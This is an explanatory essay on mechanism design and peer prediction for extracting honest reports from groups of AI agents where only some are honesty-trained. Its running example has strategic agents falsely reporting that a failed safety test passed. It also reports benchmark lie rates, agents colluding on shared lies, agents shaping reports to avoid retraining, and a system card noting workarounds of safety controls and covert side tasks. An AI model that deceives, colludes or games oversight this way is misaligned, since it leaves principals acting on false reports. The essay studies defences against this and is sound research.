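# Getting honest reports from groups of AI agents when only some are trained to be honest

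## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task over many steps and then reports on what it did or found. Companies often put several agents on one job. For example, one writes code, another tests it, and a third reviews the tests. The person or organisation that asks for the reports and acts on them is called the principal, a term from economics for someone who delegates work. The principal needs honest agents, because checking every report would take away much of the benefit of delegating, and some reports can't be checked by the principal at all. Developers can train a model towards honesty, but a group may contain agents from several makers, perhaps with only some trained this way. The question is what the principal can still learn from such a mixed group.

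For example, a company runs a safety test on a new product, which fails. The company gives the test log to five agents and asks each whether the product passed. Two of the agents are honesty-trained, meaning that developers changed their weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its responses) through training meant to make them honest. These two answer "failed". The other three are strategic agents, which give whichever report best serves their goal or reward. They are rewarded for answering "passed", so they do. The majority vote is three to two for "passed", and the company ships the product.

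Adding more agents would not help. Voting corrects errors when the voters err independently and are right more often than wrong, but here the three wrong answers share a cause. Fifty agents in the same proportions would give thirty wrong answers and twenty right ones. The company can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong, since five competent readers of one log should agree, but it can't tell which side is lying.

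### Honest, truthful and accurate

An agent is honest when it says what it believes, truthful when what it says is true, and accurate when its beliefs match the facts. If the current log shows a failure, an honesty-trained agent that opens last month's log by mistake and answers "passed" is honest but neither accurate nor truthful. A strategic agent might misread the current log as a pass and still answer "failed" because a competitor pays for that answer. Its answer would be truthful by luck, but dishonest because the agent believes the opposite.

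Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the definition of honesty exact. Let Y be the thing in question, here the test result. The answer y is honest if, given what the agent has observed, no other answer is more probable by the agent's own lights:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

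The subscript A means the probabilities are the agent's own. To count as honest, an agent that thinks failure is 60% likely must answer "failed", the same answer as an agent that is 99% sure. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same when an agent has enough information and is capable enough to use it. The five agents with the complete log meet that condition, so their honest answers are also true.

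Honesty is harder to measure than accuracy because nobody can directly read a language model's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it says so under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. Separately, the researchers ask the model the same question neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the replies are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model then reduces every reply to a definite value, and a program compares the statement with the belief and counts any mismatch as a lie. The researchers use the true answer only to score accuracy.

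Among the ten models whose lie rates Ren and colleagues list, the rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard, shows a wider spread, with honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. That score is the share of examples without a lie, so it credits evasive replies and cases where the model had no stable belief, which together make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses. An agent that dodges the company's question about the safety test would therefore get credit for honesty even though it told the company nothing.

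About a quarter of the leaderboard's examples closely resemble the safety test. In these, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) privately gives the model facts and encourages it to give the user a false account. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask whether the model in one such example is deceiving anyone or only playing an assigned role. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious fiction. When they asked GPT-4o, out of its role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model's statements differed from its beliefs, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model intended to deceive, because an actor out of character would also admit that the lines were false.

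A model with a good MASK score may not be honest in other settings. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant correlation between its own measure of dishonesty and MASK lie rates, though with only nine models it could have missed a moderate one. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared twelve models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a multi-player game and did not call MASK a reliable predictor. Winning as an impostor measures skill at deceiving more than willingness to do it, so a weak link is not surprising. Still, MASK tests one model at a time, so it does not show how that model behaves among four others.

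### Three sources of honest reports

An agent may report honestly because training changed its weights, because a prompt tells it to, or because honest reports earn it the most reward. Prompting leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Research papers often call an agent "honest" when it has only been prompted to be honest, so the difference is easy to miss.

Training can fail even when the trainers make no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. Saying what is true and saying what the engineer would conclude both earn perfect scores in training. These two policies diverge only later, on code whose faults the engineer would miss. The paper proves that no training method can guarantee the honest policy if it depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any agent over another that is equally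 capable. If the engineer instead makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up imitating the engineer. These theorems concern idealised agents that respond optimally to any change in their environment, and the first doesn't establish how often training would go wrong.

Honesty training can greatly reduce deception in teams of AI agents without eliminating it. *When Agents Collude* (2026) placed teams of agents in a simulated insider-trading scenario and found that honesty training on unrelated material cut persistent deception (keeping up a false account under direct questioning) from 62% to 30%.

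A prompt is easier to use but weaker. Ren and colleagues put an instruction to be honest and truthful before their pressure prompts, and honesty scores rose by 12.2% for a small model, Llama-2-7B, and by 8.8% for its larger sibling. Both models are old, so the sizes of these gains are weak evidence about current ones. But whoever writes the next instruction can still ask for the opposite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It goes along more often than they do with system prompts that ask for claims it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low.

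Incentives fail when they reward the wrong answer or when the agent does not care about the reward. The three strategic agents in the safety test do respond to incentives, which is a problem when those incentives reward the wrong answer.

Any one of the three sources of honesty (training, payments and prompts) can fail while the others still work. Suppose the failure is recorded in a part of the log where no human reviewer would look. A trained agent that has learned to imitate reviewers answers "passed", while a strategic agent that expects payment for answers borne out by later use of the product answers "failed". An agent prompted to report its own reading, whatever reviewers would think, may also answer "failed". Or suppose somebody slips in an instruction to present results favourably. The prompted agent follows it, but a well-trained agent may resist it, and an agent whose payments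 reward accuracy has reason to ignore it. And if the payments start to favour "passed", as they do in the original story, training or a prompt can still lead an agent to answer "failed".

### Nash equilibrium and incentive compatibility

Whether incentives work depends on what each agent expects the others to do. Game theory analyzes this using the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one per agent, where no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. In the safety test, the two honesty-trained agents answer "failed" regardless of pay, so only the three strategic agents have a choice. The table shows the average earnings of one strategic agent under three payment rules.

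| Payment rule | If the other two strategic agents answer "passed" | If the other two answer "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for answering "passed" | "passed" earns 1, "failed" earns 0 | "passed" earns 1, "failed" earns 0 |
| 1 point for matching another of the five agents, drawn at random | "passed" earns ½, "failed" earns ½ | "passed" earns 0, "failed" earns 1 |
| 1 point for answering "passed", less 20 points if a repeat test contradicts it; the company repeats one test in ten | "passed" earns −1, "failed" earns 0 | "passed" earns −1, "failed" earns 0 |

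Under the original rule, the only equilibrium is for all three agents to lie. With the matching rule, an agent that lies while everyone else reports honestly loses its point, whether the test passed or failed. The matching rule is therefore incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is each agent's best choice when the others report honestly.

This guarantee is limited because lying can also be an equilibrium under the matching rule. Three liars are in a weak equilibrium, since each sees two other agents lying and two telling the truth, and so gains nothing by switching. If all five agents were strategic, a shared lie would be fully stable, because each liar would earn 1 and a lone truth-teller would earn 0. The repeat-test rule has no lying equilibrium, provided that the fine times the chance of a repeat test exceeds the bonus, because honesty is then each agent's best choice whatever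 the others do. But the company must check some of the answers itself, which it hoped to avoid.

Nash equilibrium also considers only one agent changing its strategy at a time. Suppose the company adopts the matching rule while the strategic agents keep a smaller bonus of 0.8 points for answering "passed". When everyone is honest, a single agent that switches to "passed" gains 0.8 points but loses 1, so it stays honest. If all three switch together, each gets the bonus plus an average of ½ point for matching, a total of 1.3, which is more than the 1 point each gets when everyone is honest. Three agents that can coordinate will therefore abandon honest reporting, even though it is an equilibrium.

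### Four facts that decide how hard a case is

1. Whether the principal knows which agents are honest. A company that knows can ask those two and ignore the rest. One that knows only that two of the five are honest faces the three-to-two split with no obvious way to break it.

2. Whether all the agents know the same facts. With one shared log, any honest agent can supply the whole answer. If each agent saw a fifth of the log, and the failure sits in a part that a strategic agent read, both honest agents may answer "passed" in good faith.

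3. Whether the principal can pay rewards. For an AI agent a reward may be a score in training, or anything else its goal responds to. Without rewards the principal is left with cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody, and has to infer what it can from them. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points to a complication that most economic models lack: training can alter what the agent wants in response to what it did. An agent that knows this may choose its reports partly to avoid being changed.

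4. Whether the strategic agents can coordinate. AISI suggests that AI agents may be better at this than people, because one agent could show another some of its code or reasoning and so make a promise believable. They may not even need to communicate. Agents built on the same model could settle on the same lie separately, and AISI lists as an open problem what "independent" should mean for safety methods that rely on AI models watching one another.

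### What theory, experiment and observation can establish

A theorem holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents not yet built, but it cannot show that a given trained model meets them. AISI describes the choice as either extrapolating from the behaviour of today's models or calculating what ideal or computationally limited agents would do. In an experiment, the researcher knows that the test failed and which agents had honesty training, and can change one thing at a time, but may not know why an agent said "passed". Smith and colleagues list three possibilities that are easy to mistake for strategic deception: a trained reflex, a role the agent is playing, and a prompt that really changed its belief. They recommend varying the scenario to tell these apart. For example, an agent that answers "passed" by reflex should keep doing so even after it learns that the company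 has seen the log. Deployed agents do real tasks with real stakes, but observers usually have no answer key and catch only the misreports that somebody notices. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found workarounds of safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked, and no long-running strategic deception. It also ranks the model among the most capable that Anthropic has tested at finishing covert side tasks undetected, which makes the monitoring result harder to interpret.

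## Theory: when one honest agent is enough

Under the matching rule in the safety test, honest reporting was an equilibrium, but so was a shared lie. Economists who work on implementation theory look for rules that have no bad equilibria. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, prove that one agent with a mild preference for honesty makes such rules possible for a wide range of goals. The group must have at least three members, and all of them must know the facts. The principal does not need to know which agent is honest.

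### What purely strategic agents won't reveal

The principal's goal is a rule f, which economists call a social choice correspondence. For each possible state of the world R, f(R) is the set of outcomes the principal would accept. In the safety test, the principal wants to ship the product if it passes and hold it back if it fails. The agents know the state and the principal doesn't, so the principal sets up a mechanism, which consists of the messages each agent may send and a function that turns those messages into an outcome. A mechanism implements the rule if, in every state, its Nash equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes in f(R). Implementation is therefore stricter than incentive compatibility, which allows bad equilibria alongside the honest one.

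The economist Eric Maskin showed, in work that circulated from 1977 and appeared in 1999, that a mechanism can implement a rule only if the rule satisfies a condition now known as Maskin monotonicity. Suppose outcome a is acceptable in state R but not in state R′. Then at least one agent must have turned against a. That is, there must be an agent i and another outcome b such that i finds a at least as good as b in state R, but strictly prefers b in state R′:

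$$a \in f(R),\; a \notin f(R') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } i \text{ and } b:\;\; a\,R_i\,b \;\text{ and }\; b\,P'_i\,a$$

To see why, take a set of messages that produces a in state R and that no agent can gain by changing. Suppose that every outcome an agent prefers to a in state R′ is one they already preferred to a in R. Then no agent can gain by changing their message in R′ either, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and still produce a, which the principal does not accept in R′.

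The safety test violates this condition. Agents that want the product shipped want it whether the test passed or failed, so they are willing to make the same reports after a failure as after a pass. If every agent in the group is like this, no mechanism can get them to reveal the result unless the principal checks something independently, as in the repeat-test rule.

Maskin also proved that, with three or more agents, monotonicity is enough if the rule satisfies a further condition called no veto power. Under this condition, the principal must accept any outcome that at least n − 1 of the n agents rank first. Dutta and Sen consider this a weak requirement. Most sensible voting rules satisfy it, and it holds automatically when outcomes include money, because each agent wants the money for itself, so no two agents share a favourite outcome. But a rule for acting on facts can easily violate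 it. If two agents out of three want the product shipped regardless of the test result, the condition would require the principal to accept shipping even after a failed test.

### An agent that lies only for gain

Dutta and Sen consider mechanisms in which each agent's message includes an announcement of the state. Let mᵢ be a message from agent i that announces the true state, mᵢ′ one that announces a false state, and m₋ᵢ the messages of all the others. Agent i is partially honest if it strictly prefers sending mᵢ to sending mᵢ′ whenever the truth leads to an outcome at least as good:

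$$\pi(m_i, m_{-i}) \; R_i \; \pi(m_i', m_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; (m_i, m_{-i}) \succ_i (m_i', m_{-i})$$

Here π(m) is the outcome that the messages m produce. In all other comparisons the agent considers only outcomes. A partially honest agent therefore lies whenever a lie gets it a better outcome, and its preference for honesty affects its choice only when lying and telling the truth lead to outcomes it likes equally.

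This requirement is much weaker than the one in the MASK benchmark, where every example gives the model a reason to lie. A model that often lies under pressure could still be partially honest, as long as it doesn't lie when it has nothing to gain. The preference could come from training or a prompt, but not from payments, because a payment is part of the outcome and the definition compares messages whose outcomes are equally good.

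With this definition, Dutta and Sen's main theorem is that if there are at least three agents and at least one is partially honest, every rule that meets the no-veto-power condition has a mechanism that implements it. The rule no longer has to be monotonic.

### The mechanism and the proof

Each agent announces a state, an outcome and a positive integer. Two rules determine what happens:

1. If at least n − 1 agents announce the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is acceptable in that state, the principal carries it out.
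2. Otherwise, the principal carries out the outcome announced by the agent with the highest integer. If several agents tie, the one with the lowest index number wins.

Suppose all the agents announce the true state and the same acceptable outcome. If one agent changes its message, the other n − 1 still match, so the outcome stays the same. No agent can gain by deviating alone, so honest agreement is an equilibrium.

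If the agents don't all agree, at least n − 1 of them could each trigger rule 2, name the highest integer and get their favourite outcome. If none of them wants to do this, the current outcome must already be the favourite of at least n − 1 agents. The no-veto-power condition then guarantees that the principal accepts it.

The only remaining problem is that all the agents could agree on a false state and on an outcome that would be acceptable if that state were true. Among purely strategic agents this is an equilibrium, because no single agent can change the result. But if the partially honest agent announces the true state instead, the other n − 1 announcements still match and the outcome stays the same. The agent prefers telling the truth when doing so doesn't affect the outcome, so it switches, and the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Dutta and Sen point out that this works because the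 mechanism responds so little to any one agent. A weak preference for honesty can determine what an agent says only if the agent's announcement doesn't affect anything it cares about more.

### Three agents and a failed test

Dutta and Sen describe a state by the agents' preferences, but the proof also works when the state is a plain fact such as a test result. Suppose the product has failed the test. Agents A and B are strategic and want the product shipped, while C is partially honest. The principal adds a small prize that every agent wants and at most one can receive. The rule is to ship after a pass and hold after a failure, with no prize in either case. Each agent wants the prize for itself, so no two agents have the same favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition is satisfied.

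| Announcements after the failed test | Result | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| All three announce "passed, ship" | The product ships | C, by announcing "failed" while the product still ships |
| A and B announce "passed, ship", C announces "failed, hold" | The product ships | A or B, by asking for the prize with the highest integer |
| No two announcements match | The agent with the highest integer decides | Any agent without the prize, by naming a higher integer |
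| All three announce "failed, hold" | The company holds the product back | Nobody |

When C switches to the truth, A and B still match, so the product still ships. But C's switch gives each of them a chance to win the prize by breaking with the other, so their agreement isn't stable. Only the true announcement is stable. If C were strategic too, the shared lie in the top row would be a second equilibrium.

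The mechanism also needs the prize. Without it, A and B have nothing more to gain once the product ships, so the second row becomes an equilibrium in which C tells the truth and is outvoted. The prize can be tiny, and the principal never awards it in equilibrium, but the agents must care about it. With the prize, the mechanism also works for the original group of three strategic and two honest agents, where a majority vote gave the wrong answer.

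### Uncertain honesty and groups of two

Dutta and Sen extend the theorem to a case in which no agent is certain to be honest. C is partially honest with probability ε and otherwise strategic, and the same mechanism works for any ε above zero. Suppose the agents plan to announce "passed, ship" after a failure, except that C will tell the truth if it is honest. A can ask for the prize with a high integer. If C is strategic, B and C still match and the product ships, so A loses nothing. If C is honest, no two announcements match and A wins the prize. A therefore has a reason to abandon the plan. However, A's expected gain shrinks with ε. If C has a one-in-a-million chance of being honest, an agent might keep lying because it ignores very small gains or because its training is too noisy for them to affect its behavior.

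Groups of two are harder because when one agent announces a pass and the other a failure, the principal has no third announcement to compare them with. The outcome when they disagree must then be bad enough for each agent that neither would gain by falsely contradicting an honest partner. Dutta and Sen prove that this requirement restricts the principal even if both agents are partially honest. For instance, no mechanism can implement a rule that always accepts each agent's favourite outcome.

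Honesty still helps a pair. Without it, if the agents may have any strict preferences, a mechanism can implement an efficient rule only if that rule lets one agent dictate the outcome. (A rule is efficient if it never selects an outcome when both agents prefer another.) With one partially honest agent, the principal can choose from five options by excluding each agent's two least favourite and accepting any efficient option that remains. It also helps if the principal can respond to conflicting reports by imposing an outcome, such as no pay for either agent, that both like less than anything the principal would accept. But the rule still fails if the principal rejects the available outcome that both agents like best.

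### How much honesty, and about what

Before Dutta and Sen's work, *Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima, 2008) showed that even a slight dislike of lying can eliminate unwanted equilibria. Matsushima's agents will give up a small gain to avoid lying, whereas Dutta and Sen's honest agent prefers the truth only when it is otherwise indifferent. Suppose explaining a failure takes slightly more work than reporting a pass. Dutta and Sen's agent would lie to save the effort, but Matsushima's would tell the truth as long as its dislike of lying outweighed the extra effort. However, Dutta and Sen need only one honest agent, so their result suits a mixed group better.

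Agents that dislike lying also have to guess less about one another. Dutta and Sen describe a companion paper by Matsushima in which all the agents dislike lying and the principal can impose small fines. With three or more agents, the principal can then rely on repeated elimination, in which each agent discards any message that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then any that become worse once the others have done the same, and so on. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, need only two rounds of elimination and two agents, provided the principal can, roughly speaking, punish one agent without hurting another. The paper's 2012 version extends the result to agents that know different things, as long as the others together know whatever any one agent knows.

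Lombardi and Yoshihara (2011), in *Partially-honest Nash implementation*, worked out more precisely which rules partial honesty makes possible. Some remain impossible, including, in general settings, the rule that accepts every efficient outcome. Dutta and Sen's agents each describe the whole state, meaning the preferences of every member. Lombardi and Yoshihara found that if agents give simpler reports, describing only their own preferences or their own and a neighbour's, monotonicity is again required, though in weaker forms.

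An agent may also be honest about some things and not others. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) give each agent a list of agents, always including itself, about whom it wants to tell the truth. They prove that the full Maskin monotonicity condition is again necessary if every agent is missing from at least one other agent's list. The proof assumes that agents' preferences vary independently and that any one agent might be the only honest one. For example, suppose each of agents A, B and C is honest only about itself. When A's preferences change, B's old message is still truthful by B's standard, so B has no reason to correct what it says about A.

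The same problem could arise with AI agents whose honesty training covers reports about their own conduct but not reports about other agents. Lombardi and Yoshihara describe a partial remedy in the same paper. If the principal knows that α of the n agents are honest, it can ask each agent about itself and n − α others, provided the agent cares about telling the truth about all of them. For example, if two of five agents are honest, each agent would report on itself and three others. If only one agent is honest, each agent must report on the whole group.

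### Whether AI agents meet the assumptions

All of Dutta and Sen's agents know the true state. Agents that read the same complete log come close to this, but agents that each read a different part don't. Payment schemes for private information need a different theory. Even one honest mistake can let another agent change the outcome. Suppose A and B correctly announce the failure while C misreads the log and announces a pass. The company still holds the product back. But A can now change its message to request both shipping and the prize. Since B and C disagree, no two announcements then match, and the agent that named the highest integer decides the outcome. A simple majority vote would have tolerated C's mistake if A and B had stayed honest, but it would have given them no reason to. *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals* (Savva, 2018) mentions positive results by Ortner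 (2015) for equilibria that withstand some irrational agents.

The theorem also describes only equilibria, not how agents would reach one. Lombardi and Yoshihara's 2011 paper cites an experiment by Cabrales and colleagues (2003) in which human subjects used a classical implementation mechanism. Without fines, they reported the true state 57% of the time. Lombardi and Yoshihara reasonably take this as evidence that people have some preference for honesty, but the rate is well short of the unanimous honesty that the theory predicts. If three agents told the truth independently at that rate, all three would do so less than a fifth of the time. Training by reward won't necessarily bring AI agents closer to unanimous honesty. An agent that abandons a unanimous lie gets the same outcome as before, so a reward based on outcomes gives it no reason to learn to switch.

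The integers are the most artificial part of the mechanism. The economist Matthew Jackson criticised such integer games in 1992 because a player can always do at least as well by naming a larger number, so there is no best number to name. Real software would have to limit the size of the number, and then the proof no longer holds. Suppose the limit is 1,000. After a failed test, all three agents announce "failed", each asks for shipping with the prize for itself, and each names 1,000. Agent A wins the tie because it has the lowest index. No agent can name a higher number, so this is an equilibrium, and the product ships even though every agent truthfully reported the failure.

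Economists sometimes use a finite alternative called a modulo game, in which a calculation on the agents' numbers picks the winner. Dutta and Sen acknowledge that it is also flawed, because agents may choose their numbers at random and create equilibria that the theory excludes only by assumption. To avoid this, they propose a mechanism without numbers, but it requires every agent to be partially honest. It also requires what they call a separable domain, where the principal can reduce some agents to a fixed reference outcome, such as no pay, without making the others better or worse off.

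In this mechanism each agent announces only the state. If all agree, each gets, for example, 10 points. If exactly one disagrees with the rest, it gets 10 points and the others get nothing. In every other case nobody gets anything. An agent's report therefore never affects its own points, so a partially honest agent tells the truth whatever it expects the others to say. In a mixed group, though, the strategic agents could say anything without losing points, and the principal would again not know whom to believe. The mechanism also doesn't fit agents that care about the decision itself, because the company can't ship the product for one agent and hold it back for another.

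### Agents that coordinate their lies

Agents that switch together can disrupt honest reporting here, as they could under the matching rule. In the three-agent example, if A and B both switch from "failed, hold" to "passed, ship", their announcements match and the product ships, as both wanted. Two agents are also enough to disrupt an honest agreement in a larger group, because only n − 2 matching announcements remain and the highest integer determines the outcome. Such a pact is fragile because either partner could break it to claim the prize, but agents that can make binding promises could avoid this.

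Savva looks for mechanisms that work in strong equilibrium, where no coalition can make all its members better off by changing its messages. In Savva's mechanism, each agent announces an outcome, a state and an integer, and chooses whether to raise a flag. If all agents announce the same state and the same acceptable outcome for it, and none raises a flag, the principal carries out that outcome. If some agents raise flags while the rest agree, the flagging agent with the highest integer can replace the agreed outcome, but only with one that at least one flagging agent likes no better than the agreed one. Suppose the other agents agree to hold a failed product, and A and B raise flags to get it shipped. Both A and B prefer shipping to holding, so the principal refuses the change.

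This protection has demanding conditions. Savva assumes that every agent is partially honest, that the principal knows this, and that some outcome is worse for everyone than anything the principal would accept. The principal must also accept any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as an already acceptable one, if at least one agent is indifferent between the two. The mechanism still relies on unlimited integers.

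C's honesty alone would not be enough. Suppose C prefers to hold a failed product back, and A and B announce "passed, ship" without flags. C can raise a flag and announce the failure, but it can replace shipping only with something it likes no better, so it can't get the product held back. A and B already have what they want, and no coalition can make all its members better off.

Savva's remaining condition is that the principal never chooses an outcome when all the agents strictly prefer another. Savva proves that this condition is necessary for any mechanism that can produce every possible outcome. So if every agent wants a failed product shipped, no such mechanism can guarantee that the company holds it back, even if all the agents are partially honest.

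## Theory: scoring reports against each other

Dutta and Sen's mechanism needs agents that all know the same facts, but often each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose the company gives each of its five agents a different unit of the product to test, and nobody else sees the results. If two agents disagree, one may be lying or their units may have differed, and the company can't check which. But the units come from one production line, so each result is evidence about the others. Peer prediction uses this correlation to reward honesty, by scoring each report on how well it helps to predict another agent's report.

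### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose an agent believes that a machine will break down with probability 0.8, and announces a probability p. Its expected score is

$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln (1-p)$$

which is highest at p = 0.8. Announcing 0.8 earns −0.50 on average. Hedging at 0.5 earns −0.69, and exaggerating to 0.99 earns −0.93, because the penalty is so large when the machine keeps working. The same is true of any other belief, so the agent always does best by announcing what it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The payer can add a constant to all the scores, or multiply them by a positive number, without changing which announcement is best.

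### Peer prediction

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the forecast with. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, use another agent's report as the outcome. Agent A reports only its test result. The principal calculates what that result implies about agent B's report, and pays A the score of this implied forecast once B has reported. With a and b for the two reports, A earns

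$$\ln \Pr(b \mid a) - \ln \Pr(b)$$

The second term is the log of the probability that the principal assigned to B's report before hearing from A. A can't influence this term, so it doesn't affect A's incentives, but it makes an uninformative report worth zero.

Suppose a pass and a failure are equally likely before testing, and two agents' results match with probability 0.8. If A's and B's reports match, A earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If they differ, A earns ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. When both agents are honest, A earns on average

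$$0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.19$$

If A inverts its result while B stays honest, the reports match only 20% of the time and A earns −0.64.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in general. If B is honest and A reports its true result, the principal's forecast of B's report matches A's own, and a strictly proper scoring rule gives that forecast the highest expected score in A's view. The proof needs one condition, which they call stochastic relevance: different results must lead A to different beliefs about what B will report. If the units had nothing in common, A's result would provide no information about B's, and the principal could not use one to check the other.

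Paying agents only for matching each other's reports can fail where the logarithmic rule works. In an example from Miller and colleagues, 65% of a product's raters have a good experience, and a rater who has a bad one still thinks the next rater is 54% likely to have a good one. If the site pays for agreement, this rater earns more on average by claiming a good experience. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest bad report earns −0.69 on average and the false good one earns −0.75. The false report earns less because it implies a 71% chance that the next rater will have a good experience, while this rater believes the chance is 54%.

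The principal must know the probabilities to calculate the scores. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past reports, which works only if enough of those reports were honest. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) drops the assumption that anyone knows the agents' skills or how common each answer is, and looks for payments that keep honesty the best strategy across a range of possibilities.

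An agent may also know something about its peer that the principal doesn't. Suppose A knows that B's software records a certain kind of failure as a pass. After seeing that failure, A expects B to say "passed", so A gets a higher score by saying "passed" too. Miller and colleagues compare this to a yes-man telling the boss what the boss already thinks. They propose asking agents for such knowledge separately, so that the principal can include it in the forecast. But agents built on the same model may know a lot about one another's mistakes, and it would be hard to think of every question to ask them.

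### How many peers must be honest

The proof assumes that B is honest, but in a mixed group A may be scored against a peer that isn't. Let h be the share of honest agents among A's peers, and suppose the principal scores A against one peer drawn at random. The scoring probabilities stay fixed at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the values that are correct when everyone is honest. A match therefore still adds 0.47 to A's score and a mismatch subtracts 0.92, so A maximizes its expected score by giving whichever answer is more likely to match.

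Suppose the dishonest peers always say "passed", and A has seen a failure. If A reports it, only an honest peer that also saw a failure will match, which has probability 0.8h. If A says "passed", it matches every dishonest peer and the honest peers that saw a pass. Honesty pays when

$$0.8h > 0.2h + (1-h), \quad\text{that is,}\quad h > 0.625$$

More than 62.5% of A's peers must be honest. (If A saw a pass, it always does better to say so.)

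If the dishonest peers invert their results instead, an inverting peer that saw a pass will say "failed" and match A's honest report. Honesty then pays when

$$0.8h + 0.2(1-h) > 0.2h + 0.8(1-h), \quad\text{that is,}\quad h > 0.5$$

The table shows how much an agent that saw a failure gains on average by reporting it.

| Honest share of peers | Gain if the others always say "passed" | Gain if the others invert |
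|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0 |

In the original group of two honesty-trained and three strategic agents, half of each strategic agent's four peers are honest. Under peer prediction, it then has a reason to join the other strategic agents in saying "passed". With three honesty-trained agents out of five, 75% of each strategic agent's peers are honest, and telling the truth scores higher. Even if the two strategic agents agreed to say "passed", each would score lower than by being honest.

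The share of honest agents also determines how well the scores can offset other rewards. Miller and colleagues point out that the principal can overcome a conflict of interest by scaling up all the scores. Suppose a strategic agent receives a bonus of 0.8 for saying "passed". If all its peers are honest, lying lowers its expected score by 0.83, slightly more than the bonus. If only 75% are honest, the principal must nearly triple the scores to offset the bonus. Below 62.5%, raising the scores makes lying more rewarding.

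### Shared lies

As under the matching rule, a shared lie can be an equilibrium. If all five agents always say "passed", each earns 0.47, more than twice what honesty earns, while a lone honest report of a failure would earn −0.92. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on what the agents saw. In *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, a 2005 technical report, Jurca and Faltings find the same problem with Miller and colleagues' method under a different scoring rule. In their example, an agent with a good experience earns 0.95 if everyone always gives positive reports and 0.79 if everyone is honest.

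In a relabelled equilibrium, all the agents say "failed" for a pass and "passed" for a failure. Their reports still match 80% of the time and they still earn 0.19. A lone truth-teller would match the others only 20% of the time. Because passes and failures are equally common here, the reports look the same as they would if everyone were honest, and no rule based only on the reports can separate the two cases.

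The uninformative equilibrium is easier to discourage, for example by asking several questions. The principal gives one point when agents A and B agree on the same question and subtracts one when A's answer to one question matches B's answer to another. Honest agents average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Agents that always say "passed" score zero because the two amounts cancel, but agents that swap the two answers still average 0.3. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) work out when such a rule still favours honesty with more than two possible answers.

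### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a way to score a single question without knowing the probabilities in advance. Each agent gives its own answer and predicts how the group's answers will divide. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If x is the share of agents that gave the answer, and y is the average share they predicted (a geometric mean), the answer earns

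$$\ln \frac{x}{y}$$

The agents also earn a logarithmic score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 30% of a large group answer "failed" when the average prediction was 20%. That answer scores ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, while "passed", at 70% against a predicted 80%, scores −0.13 even though it is the majority answer. An agent that saw a failure treats its result as evidence that failures are common, so it expects more of them than agents that saw a pass do. It therefore expects the group's average prediction for "failed" to be too low, which makes "failed" the better answer for it. Prelec concludes that answering truthfully maximises an agent's expected score even when the agent thinks it is in the minority.

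The original guarantee assumes that the group is very large, that its members form their beliefs in the same way, and that the others are honest. A company with five agents from different makers meets neither of the first two conditions.

### Source, target and expert

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) presents mechanisms that need only three agents, which may have different kinds of information. The principal doesn't need to know any probabilities, because one of the agents supplies them. One agent, the target, reports its result. Another, the expert, predicts the target's report, and the third, the source, gives the expert information.

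In one of their two mechanisms, the expert makes one prediction before hearing the source's report and another afterwards. If Q is the expert's stated probability, s the source's report and t the target's report, the source earns

$$\ln Q(t \mid s) - \ln Q(t)$$

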